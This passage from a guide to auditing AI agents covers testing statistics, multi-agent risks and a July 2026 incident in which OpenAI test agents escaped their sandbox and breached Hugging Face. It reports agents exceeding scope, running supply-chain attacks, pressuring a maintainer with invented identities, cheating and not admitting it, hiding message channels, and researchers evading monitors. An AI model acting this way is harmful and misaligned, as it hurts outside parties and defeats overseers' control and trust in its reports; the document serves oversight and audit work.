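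The variety of test scenarios also matters. To test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, AISI wrote 297 scenarios that differed in the purpose of the research, its method and whether the research threatened the model's own continued operation. Each model had to complete the whole task without human help. In an extension of this test, another model writes the beginning of a task in which the agent has already started to sabotage the work, and the model under test then takes over. This lets the auditor examine behaviour that might appear only after many hours.

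The failure rate from such a test depends heavily on where the test starts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic replayed the most serious run from AISI's exercise. From one point in the transcript, its model Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would attack overall. If Mythos 5 reached a point like that in one job out of 100 and never attacked otherwise, it would attack in only 0.83% of jobs.

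Developers usually add safeguards to a model, such as filters that block attempts at hacking, and the auditor must decide whether to leave them on. AISI switches them off to find out what the model itself can do. This is sensible for a model that a thief might steal or that employees use without the filters, but it is a poor way to find out what customers will experience. An auditor of the update agent should first test it exactly as the company runs it and then, if there is time, turn off one safeguard at a time to see how much the company relies on each.

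Test results also depend on how long an agent runs and how much computing it may use. AISI found that raising the computing limit changes an agent's measured capability, so an auditor who stops every run after an hour can't rule out problems that would appear in the fifth. Longer runs need closer supervision. Since July, AISI has required its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

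### Finding actions outside the authorization

After each run, the auditor compares every affected system with its state before the run, then reads the trace to explain the differences. For the update agent, the comparison would reveal missing logs even if the agent reported success in its final message. With thousands of runs, nobody can read every trace. Anthropic searched its past transcripts in two stages. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

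Checking whether such a search finds the known incidents again is a reasonable test, but a search designed around past incidents might miss other kinds. To test for this, the auditor can plant harmless violations in the traces, as with an alert queue, and have people read a sample of the traces the software did not flag.

Asking the agent is much less reliable. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested on its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least sometimes, meaning that it pursued its goal by breaking an explicit rule or going out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When the testers questioned them afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that some may have misunderstood the rules, which is another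 reason to write the rules down first.

### Testing monitoring and shutdown

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why an auditor should measure response time from the first unsanctioned action as well as from the first alert. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, on 28 July. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the response may have taken as long as three days from the first unsanctioned action. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, and the alert came instead from AISI's general security monitoring, which had detected unusual data leaving a test system.

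The auditor of the update agent could run an unannounced drill in which the agent deletes a decoy log. The auditor would then record when the monitor raised an alert, when a person opened it, and when the agent stopped. The drill should take place in the middle of a patching job, because staff may hesitate to stop an agent for fear of leaving 200 machines half updated. Afterwards, the auditor checks that the agent's account no longer works, that its unfinished commands have ended, and that no scheduled job will start it again.

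An auditor should also test the monitor against someone trying to evade it. METR (2026) had a researcher act in place of an AI model, and the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have flagged the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring in this way. This conclusion depends on whether the company monitors the model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning is informative. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the reasoning hidden from the monitor to measure how much protection remains.

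### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the auditor runs the update agent 300 times and it never deletes a log. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the auditor to have been lucky. If the agent deletes logs with probability p on each run, and the runs don't influence one another, then the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

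(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one audit in 20 would still produce 300 clean runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in 10,000 jobs |
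|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An auditor who reports "no failures in 300 runs" should add that the test only supports a failure rate below about 1%. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure would do, which the auditor considers when grading a finding. The same arithmetic applies to shutdown drills. If staff stop the agent in 20 out of 20 drills, they might still fail up to 14% of the time.

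The rule assumes the auditor notices every failure. If the software that reads the traces catches only 80% of violations, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. The rule also assumes the runs are a fair sample of the agent's work, which is usually a bigger problem. If the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the task, the auditor has effectively examined ten cases. All ten could be clean even if 26% of the tasks in the agent's ordinary work would lead it to delete logs. Running 300 different tasks once each would usually be better, with repeats reserved for tasks where the results vary.

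AISI has published a tool called optstop that keeps adding runs where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise enough. An auditor who uses something similar should fix the stopping rule in advance, to avoid the temptation to stop while the results look good.

Time often limits the number of runs more than money does. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. An auditor can shorten the testing by running copies of the agent in parallel, but people still need time to review what the copies did.

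If some runs do fail, the auditor needs an interval with a lower end as well. The simplest textbook formula works badly when failures are rare, and with no failures at all it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. If a share q of n runs failed, its two ends are:

[q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many auditors repeated the same test, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

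### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's July exercise suits this formula because the institute published its counts. It found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

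But 8.2% is an average over very different models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

A company that uses only Mythos 5 should not take comfort from the 8.2%. The five other models had too few runs to show that they are safe. If their 44 runs were split evenly, each model had only about nine, and nine clean runs would not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

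The intervals are also narrower than they should be, because the ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its single bad run, reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. Some runs might have gone differently if AISI had cleaned up after each one. When many agents run at once, their influence on one another is a separate thing to test.

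Even a perfectly calculated interval would apply only to this test. The agents had open internet access and a difficult hacking task, and some had misconfigured prompts. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and the public can't use the models in that form. Very few people ask an agent to break into a network, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The result therefore doesn't show that 8% of ordinary jobs end in an attack on strangers. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but agents do so many jobs that even a far lower rate could produce many incidents.

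The exercise does establish that such behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it, since one well-documented run is enough to show that, whatever the rate. An auditor should keep this conclusion separate from conclusions about how often it occurs, because a developer can fairly dispute the 8.2% without casting doubt on what Mythos 5 did.

### The comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI then used this and similar incidents to build a test in which everything was simulated, including the developers who could be attacked. It gave three OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity challenges, again with the filters off, and counted how often each completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran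 supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The reliability of the ranking depends on the number of runs behind the percentages. With 48 runs per model, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks for Astra, three for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The interval would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and about 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them would be convincing. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 would not be, because even if both had a true rate of 3%, GPT-5.5 would have about a 23% chance of completing 48 runs without an attack.

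AISI also varied the instructions. Even when they stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. This addresses the main complaint about the July exercise, that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. Astra often asked permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who gave that answer would share the blame. An auditor could run the same scenarios with a plain refusal to find out how much the vague reply contributed.

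OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The test drew on lessons from the Hugging Face incident to check whether models go beyond the intended scope when tasks are difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorized targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Socket, a software security company, noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out less flattering outside findings, although the system card, the technical report released with the model, described them.

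Both results could be accurate, because the scenarios differed and one test counted any step beyond the target while the other counted completed attacks of one particular type. Astra may have learned to respect clearly marked targets while remaining willing to attack through an unmarked route. A developer can usually find some test on which its new model looks better, so the auditor should choose the test before seeing any results and focus more on disagreements between tests than on their average. AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes an evaluation with 100 varied scenarios, which should make its results depend less on the details of any single one.

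### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that auditors can agree on what happened in every run and still reach very different results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR could score the runs with cheating in three ways.

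| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would not need them under METR's standard rule but would under either of the other two. None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make it look less capable than it is. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When METR left the runs out, it lost all its data on several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval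 is more than five years of full-time work.

The best rule for scoring attempts to cheat depends on the claim being audited. If the claim is that the agent stays within its rules, every attempt counts against the agent, whether or not it succeeds. If the claim is that the agent can't do dangerous work, it is safer to assume that an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. The auditor should choose a rule before testing and also publish the results under the alternatives.

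METR published all three but did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and warns readers not to mistake the work for formal oversight.

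### When the agent recognizes the test

An agent that recognizes a test might follow rules that it would otherwise break. Models increasingly notice signs of a test, such as invented company names or an overly neat problem. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

Suppose the update agent recognizes 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 60 of 300 clean runs would then provide any information about its behaviour at work, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 5%. The auditor won't know what percentage of tests the agent actually recognizes, so the real bound is uncertain as well.

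Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. An agent that believes the targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) accepts that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of Astra's attacks, but still treats the behaviour as concerning. Without further experiments, an auditor can't tell whether a measured rate of misbehaviour is too high or too low.

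In one such experiment, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly decided that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. An honest misunderstanding should produce some errors in both directions, so AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The experiment weakens the defence that Mythos 5 thought it was only in a test, though the model might have dismissed the edited summary as part of the test.

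Auditors can also make tests harder to recognize. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in one of its own test environments. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Auditors can use exercises like this to find and remove the clues that reveal a test. They can then check the result by mixing test traces with traces from real work and asking the model to sort them. If the model does no better than guessing, recognition is less of a concern, although the model might be hiding its ability to tell them apart.

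Auditors can also search the agent's reasoning text for remarks about being in a test and compare the runs with and without them. If the update agent deletes logs in none of the runs where it mentions a test and in 4% of the runs where it doesn't, 4% is the better estimate of what the company should expect. This method fails if the agent recognizes a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning text.

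The most direct remedy is to rely less on tests. The auditor can use the company's monitoring records, which cover work that the agent had every reason to think was real, and can place decoys, such as a worthless log file, among the agent's ordinary jobs. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of Sol had detected incidents. It also warned that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If a failure rate drops from 6% to zero between two versions, the auditor should therefore ask what the developer changed in training, and whether it trained the model against the same monitor that now finds nothing.

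## Auditing systems of many agents

A system of 1,000 coding agents could be unsafe even if every agent passed its own tests without breaking a rule and staff stopped each one on time. A failure that is rare in one agent is likely to occur in at least one of 1,000, and agents affect one another through the work and messages they exchange.

### Rare failures in a large fleet

Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of changing live software without approval every time it does a job. If all 1,000 agents do one job each and their failures are independent, the chance that every job is clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one unapproved change is therefore:

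1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs without an unapproved change to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of such changes per job. That bound still allows a 63% chance of at least one unapproved change in each round of 1,000 jobs. If 1,000 agents each did ten jobs a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about ten unapproved changes a day. To support a claim that a round has less than a 5% chance of any unapproved change, the auditor would need a bound of about 0.005% per job, which requires roughly 58,000 clean runs.

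Most auditors can't test a large fleet exhaustively, so they should spend part of their effort examining what happens after a failure. An unapproved change may do little harm if a monitor reverses it within a minute, but it could be serious if 50 other agents build on it before anybody notices.

### Failures that arrive together

The 63% figure is correct only if the agents fail independently, which is a poor assumption when they run on the same model with the same standing instructions. If an oddly worded request leads one copy to skip the approval step, it will probably lead the others to skip it too. In the extreme case, all 1,000 agents fail together in one round out of 1,000, and none fail in the other rounds.

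| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each agent | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average failures per round | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any failure in a round | 63% | 0.1% |
| Failures in a round that has any | Usually one or two | 1,000 |
| Chance that an agent and its checker both fail | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The failure rate of a single agent is the same in both columns, so the auditor can't use it to determine which situation the company is in. If failures are fully shared and the oddly worded request never comes up during the tests, the auditor will see no failures, no matter how many runs there are.

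Failures that agents share, for example because they run on the same model, matter most when a company uses one agent to check another's work. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example in which two judgments are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, as with an agent and its checker, it occurs 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% of the time when they are fully shared. If either error is enough to cause harm, as in a chain where every agent has to get its own step right, sharing reduces the rate from 36% to 20%.

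Beaumaster and Schrater also measured how much errors overlap, using cooperative tasks such as the card game Hanabi. Three copies of a language model each had to infer something hidden about a teammate, such as the convention the teammate was following. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 11% and 9%. If the copies' errors were independent, all three would have been wrong only 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Claude Opus 5.5. With the better model, the second and third copies were rarely right when the first was wrong. Misreading a teammate in a game is very different from breaking a safety rule, so the exact figures may not carry over to coding agents.

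Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 3% or so of questions. A standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 0.1% to 0.5%. According to the paper, its simplest measure of correlation exaggerates this gap, but the gap remained when the analysis included only one model from each provider's family.

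An auditor can test a checking agent by collecting errors that the coding agents have actually made and counting how many the checker catches. A checker that catches 95% of errors invented for a test may catch far fewer of the errors that its own model tends to make.

Messages can also spread a failure from one agent to the next. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original articles. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would probably lose less information, but a long chain of agents can still turn a small mistake in the first agent's summary into a wrong instruction for the last.

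### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

A system can cause harm even when every agent does its job correctly. Suppose one coding agent can read the passwords for live systems but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can email outside contractors but can't read passwords. If the first includes a password in a bug report and the second forwards the report, they have leaked a password that neither could have leaked alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together.

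Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict between agents with different goals; and unwanted cooperation, for example between competing sellers' agents. The main risk for a single company's coding agents is miscoordination, while conflict becomes more likely when agents work for different companies.

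Delegation can also change how a model responds to a request. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful requests, first directly and then through another agent that could pass the task on. Four of the models fully carried out more of the requests when another agent delegated them, and two carried out fewer. The delegating agent was also under pressure to finish the task, so delegation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a model's refusal rate on its own will hold in a chain of agents, or predict whether it will rise or fall.

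System test results are also harder to interpret because of the added variance that Anka Reuel described to NPR. With 1,000 agents, the outcome can depend on which agent finishes first, what it writes in a shared file, and which agent reads the file next. A rehearsal with all 1,000 agents counts as only one observation of a failure that affects the whole fleet at once. Thirty clean rehearsals would include at least 30,000 agent jobs but would support an upper bound of only about 9.5% on the probability of such a failure per rehearsal.

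### What the auditor examines in addition

The auditor starts with a map that lists each agent's model, instructions, account and human owner, and shows which agents can give tasks to which others. The company probably has a design diagram, but agents may start new agents or contact different ones while they work. The auditor should therefore draw a second map from a month of message records and ask about every connection that appears on only one of the two maps. Marking the agents that share a model or a tool also shows which ones could fail together.

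The map lets the auditor add up permissions across agents. In the password example, the auditor would look for any path from an agent that can read passwords to one that can send messages outside the company. In another common problem, an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. Agents based on language models are particularly susceptible to this because they tend to trust requests from other agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

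One solution is to narrow authority at each step. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, allows an agent to do only what everyone before it in the chain was also allowed to do. If an employee may change only test servers, an agent working on her request can't change a live one, even if its own account could. Authority also has to end when somebody withdraws it. The auditor can check this by withdrawing the employee's permission halfway through a job and seeing whether the last agent in the chain stops.

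Agents can communicate anywhere that one can write and another can read, including shared folders, code comments and bug reports. An auditor who monitors only the official message system would miss these channels, as well as unapproved ones such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. To look for hidden channels, the auditor can give one agent a harmless made-up word and later search the other agents' inputs for it.

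Shared memory needs separate attention because a false statement can remain there long after the agent that wrote it has finished. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. An auditor should check that each entry in shared memory records who wrote it and on what evidence, and plant a harmless false entry to see whether agents question it.

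The company also needs a rule for conflicting instructions. One agent may tell a coding agent to restart a server while another tells it to keep the server running for a backup. If the coding agent obeys the latest message, the result depends on timing. The auditor should read the rule, stage such a conflict and check that the coding agent follows the rule or asks a person.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the whole system. If staff shut down a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, with time limits and a cap on the number of agents as a backup. To test this, the auditor stops the supervising agent in the middle of a job and counts how many others are still running ten minutes later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends an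 agent that watches all messages and can halt the system. Such an agent could act much faster than a person, but if it runs on the same model as the other agents, it may make the same errors.

### Tracing an outcome through a chain of agents

After an unapproved change, the auditor wants to know which agent caused it and which person authorized the work. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems because a company can solve one without the other. If 50 agents use the same account, the company may know whose request led to the change but not which agent made it. If an agent serves many employees and nobody records whom it was working for, the company knows which agent made the change but not who authorized the work.

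The traces can answer both questions if each action carries the chain of requests behind it. *SARC* sets out what such a record should contain, and an entry for one change might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of requests | Employee 4471, planning agent 12, coding agent 803 |
| Agent that chose the action | Planning agent 12 |
| Agent that carried it out | Coding agent 803 |
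| Tool | Deployment tool |
| Authority at that moment | Test servers only |
| Rules checked, with results | Live change requires approval: no approval found |

The auditor can see from this entry that the change exceeded the chain's authority and that the deployment tool made the change even though the check had failed. The numbers must identify individual running copies, because "the coding agent" could mean any of 1,000 copies. If the messages are also linked, the auditor can join the agents' separate traces into one history.

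Many companies probably can't trace everything their agents do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all of their environments. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a loan decision made by four agents that log to four separate databases. According to the logs, no agent looked at race or any other characteristic that the law forbids lenders to consider. But the examiner can't reconstruct how the agents' outputs combined, so can't confirm that none of these characteristics affected the decision. Even if each log is accurate, the lender still has to build a unified record.

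Even with complete traces, it is difficult to find the step that made a failure inevitable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts marked that step and the agent or component responsible for the failure. The researchers then tested how often AI tools could identify them.

| What the AI tool could use | Right agent | Right step |
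|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full traces and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

These tools were also given the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed. Without it, the tool with full traces found the right step only 26.1% of the time. The experts' first independent judgments sometimes differed, so part of the difficulty is in the question itself. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer methods and still found that all of them were markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. For now, an auditor should treat such a tool's answer as a lead and confirm it by changing the suspected step and rerunning the job several times.

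The answer also depends on what counts as the cause. Suppose one agent wrongly labels a live server as a test server, a second agent changes the server, and a third, whose job is to check the label, misses the mistake. Chen and colleagues would assign the failure to the third agent because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the mistake. That helps engineers decide what to repair. An auditor should probably report the wrong label as well, because the next wrong label might reach an agent that has no checker.

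Sometimes no single step is decisive. One agent might shorten the time the company keeps its logs, another might move the older logs to a temporary folder, and a third might empty the folder, each acting within its instructions. The auditor should then report the missing rule that would have prevented the combination, rather than blame one agent. Reid and colleagues recommend naming accountable people in advance, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding a single culprit.

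### When the agents belong to different companies

Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days. The buyer first sets its agent's spending limit at $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer's auditor could find this mistake in the buyer's own records. But if the supplier claimed that the purchasing agent had confirmed the new limit before closing the deal, the auditor would also need the supplier's records, which it might have no right to see.

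The companies can prepare for such disputes by keeping records that can be linked together. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes that each agent sign the tasks it passes on with a code that others can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Signatures alone can expose an impostor or an altered message, but they don't connect one step to the next, so the proposed system also links each task cryptographically to the one before it. An outside auditor can then rebuild the chain even though no single company saw all of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly aims to let a neutral party check who asked whom to do what without trusting either company.

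Reid and colleagues point out that a company's signature on a record shows that the company has committed itself to the entry, not that the event took place. A record also can't show whether a permission was still appropriate when it was used. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) warns that a permission valid in one organization may become inappropriate after several delegations. For example, a supplier's agent may have permission to read a customer's address for a delivery but not to pass it to an advertising partner. The paper leaves the interpretation of policies to people and institutions.

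Testing is harder still, because neither company can put the other's agent in its own laboratory. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared test environment where all the companies run their agents together and see the results. Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy could prevent this, and that governments could help coordinate it. If the supplier refuses, the buyer's auditor can build a range of plausible suppliers' agents, including slow, mistaken and dishonest ones. Tests against these agents provide weaker evidence, because the real agent may differ from all of them. The two companies might also use the same underlying model without knowing it, so their agents could misread a contract in the same way.

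The practical solution is for the two companies to agree on access before their agents start work. The contract could require both companies to keep linked records for a set period, give each other's auditors the entries for joint jobs, and take part in joint tests. An independent auditor could also examine both sides confidentially and report only the conclusions. No such contract exists with unknown agents on the open internet, so the auditor should assume the other agent may be hostile, test how the company's own agents respond, and state that the conclusion covers only the company's side.

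### Testing the whole system

The auditor should first run the full system on copies of its accounts, tools and data, with no connection to the outside. Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents and limited permissions, then adding more of both. The last test runs should match the live system as closely as possible and last long enough for errors to spread, because a system that behaves well for an hour might not do so for a week.

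*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) recommends saving the environment version, the task, the agents' configuration, the model's output settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices) for each rehearsal. The auditor then judges the combined record of all the agents and their messages. The saved details make a rehearsal easier to repeat, and repeats are still needed because agents vary from run to run. The framework also varies which agents take part and how they are connected, which can expose a result that depends on one favorable arrangement.

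A failure in a rehearsal may have a cause other than interaction between agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, examined 44 evaluation works and identified comparisons that isolate the effect of interaction as an open problem. An auditor can make such a comparison by giving the same jobs to a single agent, to the full system, and to the full system with one message channel closed. If unapproved changes occur in 9% of jobs with the full system but only 2% in each of the other two cases, that channel is probably contributing to them.

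Auditors can also introduce faults deliberately. They might disconnect an agent, delay its reply, corrupt its output or make two tools return contradictory results, then record whether the rest of the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. The planning agent is a sensible place to start because, in one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Auditors could tell the planner that a live server is a test server and count how many agents act on this before one questions it.

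Live traffic can reveal problems that no rehearsal included, but the auditor has to sample whole jobs rather than individual messages. Suppose a job involves five messages and the auditor reads a random 1% of all messages. The chance of getting all five messages from the job is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so the auditor would almost never see a complete job. If the auditor instead samples 1% of job identifiers and reads everything linked to each one, every selected job is complete. The auditor should sample a larger share of the jobs that cross company boundaries or use powerful permissions.

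### Who checks the tools that read the traces

Auditors of 1,000 agents will depend heavily on AI tools to find the important messages. Accounting firms are already starting to rely on such tools. Alkan (2026) reports that EY began handing part of its audit work to AI agents in April 2026 and that KPMG aims to analyse entire datasets instead of samples. Examining every record removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the tool can still misread the records.

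The audit firm does part of the checking. EY, for example, tests its tools before release and then monitors them for drift, a gradual change in how they perform. When a firm tests a tool with planted violations, some should involve several agents, because a tool that detects a forbidden command may miss a leak spread across three messages that each look harmless. The audit report can then state what share of these multi-agent violations the tool caught.

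A second tool can miss the same violations as the first, which limits its value as a safeguard. Suppose two tools each find 40 violations, 32 of which are the same, for a combined total of 48. If the tools' errors were independent, the auditor could estimate the true total as 40 × 40 / 32, or 50, and conclude that only two were missing. But if both tools overlook the same kind of violation, the true total could be far higher. The second tool should therefore run on a different model, and the auditor should still treat the estimate as a minimum.

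Someone outside the audit firm should also examine its tools, because a firm that sells faster audits has a reason to overrate the tools it uses. The Dutch financial markets regulator has made AI audit tools a supervision priority for 2026 and published 12 building blocks for their controlled use. California could ask for evidence of similar controls when auditors apply to become IVOs, since applicants must already describe their methods and technologies. It could also give every applicant the same traces with known failures and compare the results. It would need to replace the traces regularly so that nobody could build a tool just to pass the test.

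The people who check the tools also need enough experience to challenge the tools' findings. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional organization for IT auditors, told Alkan that junior staff will increasingly review machine-generated findings instead of doing the basic work themselves. A firm could give junior auditors that experience by having them trace a few jobs by hand each month before they see the tool's answer, which would also let the firm regularly measure how often the tool is wrong.

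## Investigating after an incident: the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. The researchers answered a list of questions instead of judging OpenAI against criteria, so it wasn't an audit in the strict sense. But they faced most of the problems an auditor faces, in a case where the agents had already done harm.

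### What happened, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. However, the agents could install software packages from a shared internal server, and some found ways to leave messages on it.

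| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another on the package server |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the agents and advise that the run can continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI replaces it and restarts the tests |
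| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems until the company cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
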